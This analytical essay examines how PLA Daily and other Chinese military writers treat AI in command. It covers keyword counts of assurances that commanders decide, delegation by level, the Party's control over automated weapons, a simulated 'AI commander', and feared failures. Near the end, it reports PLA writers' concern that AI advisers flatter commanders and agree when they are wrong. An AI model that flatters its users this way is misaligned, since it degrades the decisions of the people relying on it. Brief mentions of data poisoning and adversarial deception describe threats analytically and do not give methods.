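### Counting the assurances

Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and picked out about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then searched the full text for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases that appeared close together. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander and not a machine. Typical wording was "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

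Lim gives the counts for 2018 and 2025, the first and last full years. The growth rates and shares below follow from them.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 160% (2.6 times as many) |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 240% (3.4 times as many) |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7%, or about 1 in 21 | 6.1%, or about 1 in 16 | 1.4 percentage points |

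Articles containing the assurance increased by about 19% a year, while the coverage grew by about 15%. If both had grown at the same rate as the coverage, PLA Daily would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025 instead of 153.

The difference shrinks when the assurances are compared with articles linking AI to command, which Lim reports roughly tripled over the same years. This is a better comparison because many articles that mention drones have no reason to discuss who commands. If the articles on AI and command tripled exactly, 135 assurances would have kept pace. PLA Daily's writers therefore seem to give the assurance about as often as before, or slightly more often, when the subject comes up. Even so, an army preparing its officers to take orders from machines would probably have let the assurance fade as AI improved, whereas the number of PLA Daily articles giving it rose from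 less than one a week to about three.

The method has limits, most of which Lim acknowledges. Lim sorted the articles by keyword alone, so the figures show how often certain wording appears, not what each writer meant. A search for "human-in-the-loop" could presumably catch an article about American policy. Lim says the idea of AI replacing commanders gets almost no support in PLA Daily, but gives no count of articles that predict it, and a few certainly exist.

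Lim also looked at the language writers use to defend human command. Operational framings, which refer to commanders, battlefields and the chain of command, outnumber Party-control framings by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against concluding from this that Chinese worries about AI are purely professional, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate matters in the PLA. An officer who writes that commanders are irreplaceable is also protecting his profession, whether from algorithms or from political interference, so the ratio is not a measure of writers' motives.

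Subject to that caution, the ratio is slightly surprising. Lim's evidence suggests that the Chinese leaders' newspaper rarely ties the case for human command to the Party's authority, as it might have if those leaders distrusted machines for political reasons.

### Somebody has to answer for it

On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily printed an article about AI's role in military decisions. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the writer favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, commanders would make the final decision, and AI would help carry out their plans under some human oversight. The writer argued that AI lacks self-awareness and so can't reflect on what it has done or take responsibility for it, whereas a commander can do both and change his plan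 as a result.

Lim quotes the same idea from another article, published in 2025, whose author argued that AI can't settle who holds authority because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Chinese writers rely on this reason for human command more than any other.

Leaving the decision to a human commander is appealing because he can lose his post or go to prison for attacking the wrong target, whereas a program can't be punished. Harari similarly argues that dictators can't frighten an AI the way they frighten their subordinates.

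But this argument doesn't show that a commander must make each decision himself, because people often answer for decisions they did not make. A ship's captain is responsible if the ship runs aground while he is asleep, and a brigade commander answers for battalions he can't see. By the same rule, a commander could switch on an automatic weapon and answer for whatever it did next. To show that he must decide each time, a writer would have to add that there is no point in punishing someone for what he could neither foresee nor prevent.

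The New Year's Eve article takes something close to this extra step. It says commanders should make the final decision, partly to protect against errors from AI's black-box nature. But AI is a black box to the commander too. Suppose the software recommends striking a building and puts the chance that it is an enemy headquarters at 90%. If the commander has time, he can send a drone for another look. If he doesn't, he can only trust the number or ignore it, and he will answer for the result either way. Holding him responsible may suit his superiors, who can blame him if the strike goes wrong, but it doesn't help him make a better decision.

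An AI adviser might also agree with a commander when he is wrong, which would make his final say a poor safeguard. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a PLA Daily article whose author feared that AI's tendency to flatter its users would erode the quality of command decisions.

### Can a machine be cunning?

Another argument for human command is that people have abilities that AI lacks. The New Year's Eve writer thought that AI works within limits fixed in advance and seldom does anything original, whereas a commander can notice an enemy's weakness and exploit it. Takagi (2025) notes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that some Chinese articles limit the claim to current AI, which they say can assist planning but not completely replace people.

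Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, found many arguments of this sort in a survey for CNA, an American defence research organisation. They read 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, starting from the day Xi told a Party congress that the PLA would speed up its use of AI. Three-quarters of the articles came from newspapers run by the military, mainly PLA Daily, and over a quarter had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that newspaper writers often pass over technical problems, and that their opinions may not match official policy or the systems the PLA is building.

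Most of the writers believed machines would not completely replace people. Some said war is an art as well as a science, and that machines are good only at the science. One pointed to the PLA's history of defeating stronger enemies through flexible tactics, which he thought no machine could imitate. He also argued that people would be better at finding the weak points in an enemy's intelligent weapons, since every weapon has some.

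Several writers drew on Marx and Mao, who taught that people are the decisive factor in war. The writers added that people will still have to design, build and manage the machines, and that the aim of war is to influence a human enemy. All this may be true, but it doesn't settle who should decide, because people can design programs that outperform them, as they have in chess.

In March 2016, before most of these articles appeared, a match of the board game Go had already challenged the belief that machines lack cunning. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Kania describes high-level PLA seminars on the match, and strategists who saw it as proof that AI could do the kind of complex planning that war requires. This conclusion was too strong, since Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. Still, AlphaGo had used moves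 that people found original to outplay a master at a game that Chinese strategists compare with war.

### The battlefield singularity

Some of the PLA thinkers whom Kania read predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with combat run by machines.

Their reasoning relies on the OODA loop, a theory of combat by the American air force colonel John Boyd that Chinese officers often cite. In this theory, each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side can act again before the enemy has understood its last move. AI would speed up every step, so a side that stops to ask a person for approval would always be responding to a situation that had already changed.

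Missile defence is the easiest case to picture. If a missile travelling at one kilometre per second comes into view 30 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. If an officer takes ten seconds each to approve the identification of the missile, the choice of weapon and the decision to fire, the missile will reach the ship by the time the last approval is given.

In the future that Kania describes, the commander moves from being in the loop to being on the loop but keeps ultimate authority. Machines do most of the fighting, while people plan, administer and command. Kania found it noteworthy that PLA thinkers openly discussed going further and taking people out of the loop, which the American military did not officially accept. But she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, and warned that its officers probably disagreed among themselves.

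Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found a minority who expected machines to take over. They cite four articles in particular:

- One writer expected AI command systems to run through the OODA loop so quickly and so well that they would replace people.
- Another concluded from AlphaGo's victory that neural networks, the type of software behind it, would take people out of the loop.
- A third thought that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could.
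- The fourth article gave advanced AI sole responsibility for coordinating operations, controlling the pace of battle and making decisions.

All four appeared in PLA Daily in 2019. Its editors printed predictions that the human commander would be replaced as well as repeated assurances about him, so we can't tell from Lim's counts alone what the army has settled on. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought it had not yet settled on anything.

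The majority and the minority are also hard to tell apart. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite three of those four articles a second time, for the view that machines will not completely replace people. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote one of the three, and Iida describes his argument in more detail in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. Li expected people and machines to share decisions at first, with people making the high-level ones that call for some artistry. A "cloud brain" would come next, a network that links scattered units and supports their decisions even under cyberattack. If neural networks kept improving, he thought AI might become more self-aware and make strategic decisions without human involvement.

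Li, then, supports human command for now but thinks it may not always be right. The New Year's Eve writer seems to treat it as permanent, but argues for it partly on the grounds that AI lacks self-awareness, which Li thought it might acquire.

### Delegating without giving up command

Iida, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that most Chinese writers expected people and AI to make decisions together. One group wrote that today's command computers are external tools that help a commander's brain, while future ones will be an extension of it. They called the result a "command brain". Another writer thought the software would have to prompt commanders to decide, because they could not keep up with the changing battle by themselves.

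The writers Iida read variously called this arrangement "joint decision-making", "joint decisions" and "mixed decisions". Iida took the inconsistent terms as a sign that they had not agreed on who does what. The word "joint" also leaves open whose decision prevails when the commander and the software disagree.

Yuan Yun and two co-authors, from the Academy of Military Sciences, gave a more exact answer in PLA Daily in April 2019. As Iida reports it, they divided command by level:

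- **Tactics.** AI would play the central part in choosing targets and permitting attacks. In air defence, missile defence and the defence of computer networks, it should have command authority, because people react too slowly.
- **Campaigns.** Commanders could hand over some of their authority to plan operations, assign tasks, select targets and allocate resources.
- **Strategy.** People would keep control of personnel, of when fighting starts and stops, and of weapons that could cause mass casualties. AI would only assist them, however much it improved.

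Most of the writers in the CNA survey broadly agreed that people should be firmly in command of strategy but have only limited control over machines at the tactical level.

Another way to delegate is to divide the mission into stages. Two writers in the survey wanted people to deploy the weapons, choose the targets, assign the missions and define success. The weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. An article in PLA Daily (2023) applied a similar idea to crewed and unmanned vehicles or aircraft that fight together. The crew sets a starting point, an end point and limits on what may happen in between, and the unmanned platform carries out the order "relatively autonomously", keeping formation and avoiding threats without further instructions. The author admitted that existing unmanned platforms had little autonomy, so much of this was still a plan.

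Both methods resemble the way a general commands people. He gives a colonel a task and leaves the details to him, and everyone still considers the general in command. The comparison fails when the order no longer suits the situation. A colonel can call to say that the bridge is full of refugees, and if nobody answers, he can guess what the general would want. The unmanned partner relies on limits that someone set beforehand, and that person may not have thought of refugees.

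### Where the answers conflict

The writers disagree most plainly about air defence. Yuan and his co-authors wanted to give the machine authority to act. The New Year's Eve writer argued the opposite, observing that even advanced autonomous missile defence systems typically rely on human operators for the final decision so that someone is accountable. Yuan and his co-authors were proposing a change and the later writer was describing current practice, so both could be right about the facts, but they recommend different things. The army may have grown more cautious in the five years between the two pieces, or the editors may have allowed two authors to differ.

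The legal scholar Chen Cong offered a third answer in 2018, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise. If an air-defence system decides so fast that people have no part in the decision, its developer is liable for what goes wrong. If people and machines decide together, the people are accountable for their own errors. If AI only supplies data and predictions, the commander is responsible for what follows. Chen's first rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a commander can bear responsibility for war. It is also a strange rule for an army, because the engineer who wrote the code may have retired years before the missile is fired. Other writers in the survey said that arms dealers, purchasers and maintenance crews might also be to blame, and some feared that nobody would feel guilty if so many people shared the blame.

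They also disagree about who should pick the target. Yuan's group would let AI choose targets in tactical combat, while the two writers who split the mission into stages would have people choose them. One writer insisted that commanders at every level must personally decide to begin operations and issue the orders, and he called total autonomy for machines a disaster for humanity.

Yuan's group did allow for exceptions, saying that people should command directly even in tactical combat when the case is politically sensitive, the objective is special or the surroundings are complex. But someone has to recognise such a case before the weapon fires. The Soviet officers who shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 believed it was a spy plane. A system that made the same mistake might treat the interception as routine and never call a human. If a person has to check every target in case it is sensitive,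 the system loses most of its speed.

Some of these differences may reflect people's jobs. Iida mentions the work of Asano Ryo, who sees theorists as enthusiastic and practitioners as more cautious. Kania also expected technical officers and operational commanders to differ in how well they understood AI and how much they wanted it.

### Which commander?

"The commander decides" could also refer to commanders at different levels. Kania describes a PLA habit called skip-echelon command, in which senior officers use modern communications to bypass the levels below them and direct units themselves, sometimes down to individual weapons systems. She links it partly to distrust of subordinates. AI might appeal to such officers as a way around weak or poorly trained staff. But leaders who dislike delegating to people may also dislike delegating to machines, and Kania thought the PLA's centralised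 habits could push it towards AI or away from it. One writer in Iida's study believed that the traditional vertical chain of command would not survive intelligentized warfare.

A human commander could still have the final say in most of these outcomes. That commander might be the captain of the ship under attack, or a general a thousand kilometres away who has used AI to take over the captain's job. Either would satisfy the New Year's Eve writer's demand for human judgment, but the general would know less about what was happening around the ship and have more ships to think about.

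A brigade commander in the PLA also has to share major decisions with his commissar and the Party committee, except in an emergency. If war becomes as fast as these writers expect, most decisions will fall under that exception, and the committee will mostly vote on decisions the commander has already carried out.

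## How is the rule that the Party commands the gun applied to AI?

A Party committee that mostly votes on decisions after they have been made has lost some of its control over the army, but writers in PLA Daily seldom raise this concern. In Lim's count for War on the Rocks, the newspaper's operational arguments for human command outnumber its arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one.

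The Party hasn't done much to redesign its controls over the military. In a working paper for the University of Tokyo, Lim (2024) describes how the PLA reorganised itself for war, with a separate Rocket Force, a central logistics command and new units for space and cyberspace. The Party committees and political commissars stayed largely as they were. The rule that the Party commands the gun therefore still works through institutions designed for people, and how it applies to AI mostly has to be inferred.

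### Loyalty on one page, algorithms on another

PLA Daily has separate pages for ideology and military theory. In June 2021, a writer on the ideology page called for regular "political check-ups" to test officers' loyalty (PLA Daily, 2021). The writer wanted Party organisations to consider political effects when planning operations and to estimate the political consequences when carrying them out. The Party's absolute leadership, the writer argued, should reach every grass-roots unit and soldier directly.

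A more recent article in China Information News (2026), a newspaper linked to the state statistics bureau, describes the principle that Party organisations go wherever the army's missions extend. Naval escort groups off Somalia have temporary Party committees, and an air force division sets up temporary Party organisations for missions outside China. The article also repeats Xi's demand that the gun stay in the hands of people loyal to the Party.

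These measures all apply to people. A drone cannot undergo a political check-up or join a Party group, so if the principle covers unmanned forces, it presumably applies to the people who program, launch and repair them.

The article on PLA Daily's military theory page that comes closest to linking Party command with AI is from April 2020. It argued that Xi's military thought must guide all new ideas about how to fight, and that whoever achieves dominance in machine intelligence will control the battlefield (PLA Daily, 2020). But Xi's thought was meant to guide the officers who develop those ideas, and the article contains no instructions for engineers on what to do differently.

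Nine days later, another author warned in PLA Daily (2020) that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. The author was writing about people in general, and worried that faster decisions would tempt states to strike first. A political officer could apply the same warning to the Party's supervision.

Official Chinese doctrine may tie military AI to Party control. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), a secondary source, reports that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, treats intelligentized warfare as inseparable from Party guidance. Mayer infers that Chinese military AI might have to meet tests of political reliability, perhaps through filters on its training data. This is plausible, since a language model trained on accounts of Xu Qinxian's trial might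 give a staff officer unwelcome advice. But Mayer quotes no passage from the textbook, and some of the article's references don't match its source list, so the claim needs checking against the original.

A handful of articles can't show how often Chinese writers connect the Party with AI, and the army may discuss the connection more fully in unpublished documents. Still, the Party's published material on its committees and commissars is enough to show where machines would cause problems.

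### The emergency rule

The Party runs military units by combining collective leadership with individual responsibility, as The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’* explains. This can cause friction even without AI. In *從中共新修訂「政工條例」*, a Taiwanese study of the PLA's 2003 rules on political work, Chen Chin-ping expected the contradiction between the Party committee's unity and the leaders' separate responsibilities to become more obvious.

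Speed makes it worse. In May 2021 a writer in PLA Daily (2021) listed how long it took to get from observing to acting in recent wars:

| War | Time from observation to action |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost none, for drones that both find and strike |

The list probably compares different kinds of task, because planning a day of air strikes takes longer than firing at a lorry that a drone has just spotted. Still, a committee that can meet several times in three days would struggle to meet even once in ten minutes.

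The emergency rule lets a commander act first in such cases and report to the Party committee afterwards. *Should Modern Western Militaries* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, mentions this power only for the commander, while the US Army paper on political officers gives it to the commissar as well. Outsiders can't easily settle such details because the Party did not release the full text of its Political Work Regulations when it revised them in February 2021, as the Taiwanese officers Chen and Chuang noted in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」* (2021).

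In an example with invented figures, a Chinese destroyer detects an anti-ship missile skimming the waves 24 kilometres away. The crew need 15 seconds to identify it. The ship's interceptor must hit the missile at least six kilometres out and takes ten seconds to fly that far. The missile's speed determines whether the ship can intercept it in time.

| | Missile at 300 metres per second | Missile at 900 metres per second |
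|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 80 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Latest moment to launch the interceptor | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time left for a decision after identification | 35 seconds | None (5 seconds too late) |

Against the slower missile, the captain has 35 seconds. That is too little time to consult the committee, since hearing five members for a minute each would take five minutes. He therefore fires on his own authority and reports to them later. They can ask him what he saw and whether he followed his orders, and they can punish him if he shot down an airliner. The emergency rule works here much as it must have been meant to.

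The faster missile leaves the captain no time to decide. The interceptor has to launch before the crew know what they are shooting at, so he can save the ship only if he has already switched the system to automatic. He may have done that hours earlier, when there was time to hold a meeting.

The committee could therefore keep its role by voting in advance on where the ship may use the automatic setting, for how long and against what sort of target, much as it approves other plans. The published descriptions of the emergency rule are too general to show whether any ship's committee does this. A missile's speed would not prevent such a vote, and the Party's claim to lead collectively would be more believable if members had voted on the settings than if they only heard about the result.

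The captain's report to the committee afterwards would be less useful, however, because he could explain why he turned the system on but not why it fired at one radar contact and ignored another. He would need the engineers who built it to explain that, and they probably wouldn't be on board.

### Who loses influence when software drafts the plan?

Software that drafts plans would do the job of a brigade's staff. The commissar would keep all his formal powers, including his vote in the Party committee and his power to approve the plan.

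A planning program would also leave the commissar his influence over people's careers, though it isn't clear how far this extends to the commander. Wortzel, a retired American colonel who has long studied the PLA, says in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) that the commissar controls promotions, awards and the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Wortzel thinks the commissar tends to dominate the partnership. The US Army's training command (T2COM, 2025) says that the political officer has no specific input into the commander's evaluation but does report on his loyalty.

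The commissar's influence on the plan itself is less secure. A human staff takes hours or days to write a plan, so he can ask questions and object before the officers have settled on an answer. Software might deliver three finished options in a minute, each with estimated losses and a chance of success. A commissar who dislikes the best-scoring option would have to argue against a score when he may not understand how it was calculated. The commander might not understand it either, but he has the training to notice that, for example, a river crossing looks too optimistic.

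According to Pan, a retired Taiwanese air force colonel, Xi Jinping told a 2014 conference on political work that political officers must study military affairs, command and technology. In July 2025, PLA Daily announced Party rules that set new standards for political officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* interprets the rules as a way to put more political officers into frontline operations, where they could lead units that lost their commanders. As described in these accounts, neither measure mentions planning software, but both would make it harder for a commander to keep his commissar out of the operations room.

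A commissar might even gain influence if he helped to set up the software. Someone has to set how it weighs speed against casualties and which buildings it must never recommend as targets. PLA Daily says Party organisations should estimate the political consequences of military action, so he would be a natural choice for this job. If he entered a rule against striking near a foreign embassy, the software would apply it to every draft, including the ones he had no time to read.

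That is true only if the brigade can change its own software. If a higher headquarters chooses the settings and sends the same version to everyone, the commander and the commissar both lose influence to the people at that headquarters.

### Orders from the top

Under what Western armies call mission command, a superior gives a subordinate a goal, the resources and a deadline, and the subordinate works out how to achieve the goal. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when battlefields had become too large for one general to see. It requires officers who can think for themselves and superiors who trust them.

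Some Chinese officers would like to try mission command. In 2022 four colonels and senior colonels published an article in *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, that traced the idea through US Army manuals from 1905 onwards and cautiously suggested that the PLA could learn from it. Wortzel believes they quoted Engels, Mao and Xi partly to protect themselves from criticism for praising a Western method. He also mentions a 2021 article in PLA Daily that described mission command favourably, and a 2018 exercise in which trainee sergeants ran a whole missile battery instead of only doing their own jobs.

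Wortzel doubts that Xi shares their enthusiasm. He thinks Xi encourages innovation in weapons design but not in combat. AI would suit him because commanders, commissars and soldiers wouldn't need to interpret anyone's intentions. They would follow orders from the centre and rely on automated decisions for coordination. Wortzel expects this to make the PLA vulnerable to cyberattack and jamming, and to cause conflict with officers who prefer mission command.

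Wortzel's paper has good evidence that Party culture discourages initiative and that some officers want more initiative anyway. It has weaker evidence that automation will replace initiative. The only Chinese document he cites for that claim is a 2014 notice about making training more realistic. His prediction is reasonable, but it is his own inference about Xi's plans.

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, feared that Western armies would centralise command too. Once a headquarters can watch a battle live, they argued, the commander may act less like a coach and more like a chess player who moves every piece himself. Political leaders might bypass their staffs, and the levels of command between the capital and the battlefield might lose their purpose. Western doctrine already favoured mission command, but the technology made that doctrine tempting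 to ignore.

If AI let the Central Military Commission direct individual company-level units, the Party would command the gun more directly than ever. But the Party committees in between would have little left to decide, because their superiors would already have sent the orders to the troops. This would strengthen the Chairman Responsibility System and weaken collective leadership, which a ruler might well accept. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that PLA leaders could seek AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty if corruption persists at the top. She also lists political risk among the obstacles to building such a system, which she considers some way off.

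### A swarm without a commissar

Other Chinese writers expect AI to decentralise control. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a study of how AI changes the form of war, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) predicted that cheaper and more capable unmanned units would make possible networks without a fixed centre at the tactical and campaign levels. These networks would be more flexible than today's forces and harder to destroy, since losing one headquarters would not disable the whole network. Jia and Wang are civilian academics, so they had less reason than an officer to consider what this would mean for the Party's control.

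The navy has published similar ideas. Zhang, writing in People's Navy, expected weapons with little or no central control to become common alongside centralised ones, and thought this would completely change human-centred decision-making. Zhao and Su (2024) praised unmanned forces in *Dominating the Battlefield*, an article in the same series. According to a summary by the US Naval War College institute that translated it, one of their points is that such forces are more flexible because they don't need command and control.

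Taken literally, that would alarm a Party that insists on commanding the gun. Zhao and Su presumably meant that drones can carry on when they lose contact with their operators. But this is also when the Party has the least control over them. Suppose a ship launches 100 drones that divide up targets among themselves, and the enemy then jams their radio links. If Beijing agrees to a ceasefire ten minutes later, it can't tell them to stop. A human unit that lost contact would still have a commissar, who might guess what the Party wanted or could take over from a commander who went too far.

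The Party could reduce this risk by limiting how far the drones fly or making them shut down after a set time. Either limit would also make the drones less useful in the kind of war the navy wants them for.

Both predictions can come true in the same army. The Party might tighten its control over ordinary operations. In a major war, however, a strong enemy can jam the links that central control needs, so the Party might have to either loosen control or fight less effectively.

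### The AI commander in Shijiazhuang

In 2024 a Chinese team gave an AI program supreme command of a simulated army. Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer, led the team at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, which described the work that May in a Chinese journal on command and simulation. Stephen Chen then reported it for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*.

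The program played the top commander in large simulated wars involving every branch of the PLA, and it learned as the games went on. Its designers wanted it to resemble a human commander, so they gave it a commander's experience, ways of thinking and personality, including weaknesses. A simulation that assumed perfect generals would probably be a poor guide to real wars.

Chen writes that the program is strictly confined to the laboratory. He says China forbids AI from leading its armed forces, the army must obey the principle that the Party commands the gun, and only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA. He adds that drones and robotic dogs at the front may get more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters.

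This is the clearest link between Party command and AI in any account of a particular Chinese project, but Chen draws it himself and doesn't attribute it to Jia's team. He credits the team with saying that military AI has both potential and risks, and that their project offered a "viable" way to deal with the problem. Readers who cite the story as proof that Chinese scientists locked up an AI for the Party's sake are claiming more than he attributes to the team.

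The confinement may also have an ordinary explanation that doesn't involve political doctrine. The team built the program to command simulated forces, so one would expect it to stay in a laboratory.

Chen may still be right about what would happen if someone proposed connecting the program to real units. That would conflict with the Chairman Responsibility System, which gives final authority to a particular man, but using the program to advise him would not. The program could influence a real war without anyone breaking the rule if the team showed a general a plan that had won many simulated wars and the general made the final decision, as articles in PLA Daily recommend.

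### Do people still decide wars?

In 1938, when Japan was far better armed than China, Mao wrote that weapons matter in war but people decide the outcome. The four officers who wrote about mission command in 2022 cited Engels for the same idea, that people's will and bravery win wars. The idea also appeared early in discussions of AI. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (Hsieh 2020), a Taiwanese study of the PLA's views on intelligentized warfare, cites a November 2017 article whose title calls for military AI to highlight the role of people.

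The doctrine has some support as a claim about fighting, because courage and skill made up for poor weapons to a certain extent in the Korean War. In the winter of 1950–51, Chinese troops with little artillery and hardly any air cover drove American-led forces back from the Chinese border and took Seoul. The following spring, American firepower stopped their offensives and killed enormous numbers of Chinese soldiers.

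The doctrine is harder to test when applied to AI, because its defenders can protect it from almost any evidence. Zhang separates the form of war, which AI can transform, from its essence, which he says is still politics with bloodshed. In his view, machines may take over control of weapons, but officers, soldiers and ordinary people will determine who wins. Even if drones did all the fighting, Zhang could still say that people had started the war and chosen its aims.

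The doctrine can also support opposite policies. The four officers used it to argue for giving junior commanders more freedom. Other writers use it to defend the senior commander's authority against software. A political officer could use it to argue for more political work, since he is responsible for soldiers' will and bravery.

Mao's words evidently haven't stopped people from publishing less comforting views either. In February 2020 a writer in PLA Daily (2020) said that informatized war had kept the human in the loop, whereas intelligentized war would put "data in the loop". People would become assistants to autonomous machines in reconnaissance and data processing. This is a narrower claim than that machines will decide wars. According to *China's Command Revolution*, many PLA scientists and strategists have settled on the need to integrate people and machines more closely, especially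 in command. This largely uncontroversial goal leaves open how people and machines would divide the work.

### Can Party meetings govern machines?

Chung, a scholar who explains Chinese military innovation through Marxist theory, argues that the Party's routines teach the armed forces to restrain themselves and follow rules. Chung also argues that where people and machines work together, these routines reduce "information asymmetries," in which one person knows something important that another doesn't. Many analysts, by contrast, expect the PLA's new technology to make war more likely.

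For example, a drone operator might notice that his software mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats at dusk, but say nothing because his unit is about to be graded on an exercise. At the next Party meeting, where members have to criticise their own and each other's mistakes, a colleague could bring it up. The commissar could then report the problem through his own channel to someone who can fix it, even if the commander would have preferred to keep quiet. An army without commissars would have to rely on inspectors or the operator's conscience.

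The same meetings could keep an operator silent. Wortzel describes sessions in which Party members isolate people who don't accept the official view and press them to confess their deviations. Xi has told the PLA to speed up its use of AI, so an operator who says the new system doesn't work may seem to have the wrong attitude. If he does speak up, Party members may blame his training when the fault is in the software.

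Party routines can also reveal only what somebody already knows. Criticism won't uncover a software fault that no one has noticed, or explain choices by the software that no one understands.

The Party's record with its own officers also gives some reason for doubt. In 1989 Wang Fuyi, a commissar whose job was to keep the Party informed, blacked out Xu Qinxian's words. A political officer today might be just as tempted to edit the log of a machine that had embarrassed his unit.

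## In what ways do Chinese military writers fear AI will fail them?

Chinese military writers fear that AI will learn from the wrong data, break down, be deceived by an enemy, give advice nobody can explain, or start a war by accident. In June 2026, one writer added that it might agree too readily with its commander. These writers say much less about whether AI would serve the Party faithfully.

### Two surveys of the doubts

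For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) searched a Chinese academic database for papers that paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022 and based his findings on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from ministries, other companies or authors who named no employer.

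Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. Ordinary Chinese officers read the newspaper, and he found that 132 of the articles, just over a third, dealt with military AI.

Takagi and Bresnick both found writers who expected a great deal from AI but also knew its faults, and both thought these writers' worries resembled American ones. Neither survey shows how common the worries are. Takagi says that many articles raised dangers but gives no count. Bresnick chose his 59 papers because they discussed obstacles, and his search terms would favour papers about nuclear stability, so escalation naturally comes up often. Because open criticism can damage a career, he also treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA lacks it. This is sensible, but some authors had other reasons to complain. One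 of his sources on the poor quality of Chinese sensors is the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who went on to ask for state funding.

The surveys are also getting old. Almost all the papers in Bresnick's survey predate ChatGPT, and the articles in Takagi's come from its first full year. Some writers in Takagi's survey complained that ChatGPT couldn't take in new information in real time, but current systems can look up documents while they work. The shortage of military data is a more lasting problem, because a better model doesn't give the PLA more experience of war.

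### An army with no recent war to learn from

Software that identifies targets learns from examples, and China has not fought a war for over four decades. Some of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied therefore doubt that the PLA has the right examples. Exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, and simulations take a lot of time and money. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper, so other units can't use it to train their systems.

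A war would produce more data, but not necessarily useful data. Drone footage and intercepted messages arrive without the labels that someone can add to training pictures when they know what each one shows. The enemy also puts out decoys, and an analyst may never learn whether the shape under a net was a missile launcher or a wooden model. The writers Takagi read also point out that the software works by finding correlations, and that faulty data produces false ones. If every launcher in the training pictures had stood beside a fuel truck, for example, the software might identify fuel trucks as launchers.

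An enemy can cause such mistakes deliberately. It might paint a truck with a pattern that makes the software identify it as a bus, or slip false examples into the training data so that the software learns the wrong lesson. In May 2020 a writer in PLA Daily called AI fragile against such "poisoned" data and noted that armies routinely break into each other's systems. The fear is realistic. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei urges Taiwan's navy to use polluted data and decoys to defeat Chinese planning software, which he believes can infer where hidden Taiwanese forces are.

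An intruder might even take control of the weapons. Writers in Bresnick's sample cite a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced armies are vulnerable. Others worry that an army can't tell whether an enemy is already inside its networks.

Most of these failures would first affect the people using the machine, which might ignore a real target or attack their own side. The Chinese writers Bresnick cites expect that soldiers who don't trust their equipment will use it badly or not at all.

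### Advice without reasons

The same mistakes reach a commander later, as part of a recommendation. If he can't follow the reasoning, he may reject good advice. He may also accept bad advice because the machine is usually right, which is called automation bias. Both fears appear in Bresnick's papers.

A writer in PLA Daily took this further in an article that People's Daily's website carried on 5 November 2026, arguing that AI has hidden uncertainty in every step of command rather than removing it. Suppose that one program detects a ship, another identifies it, a third predicts its course, a fourth guesses its intentions and a fifth recommends an attack. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. The commander sees one recommendation and may think it is 95% reliable.

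PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), which the same website had carried two days earlier, enthusiastically described how AI could improve every stage of an operation. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in August Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called for algorithms to produce the best plans and for AI to automate decisions in real time. The doubters and the enthusiasts mostly agree that the armed forces should use AI. Zhang, for instance, warned naval personnel against both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything.

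### The machine that agrees with you

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily published an article on AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI to flatter its users. Its writer called this a "severe threat" and thought it far more dangerous in an army than in daily life, according to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

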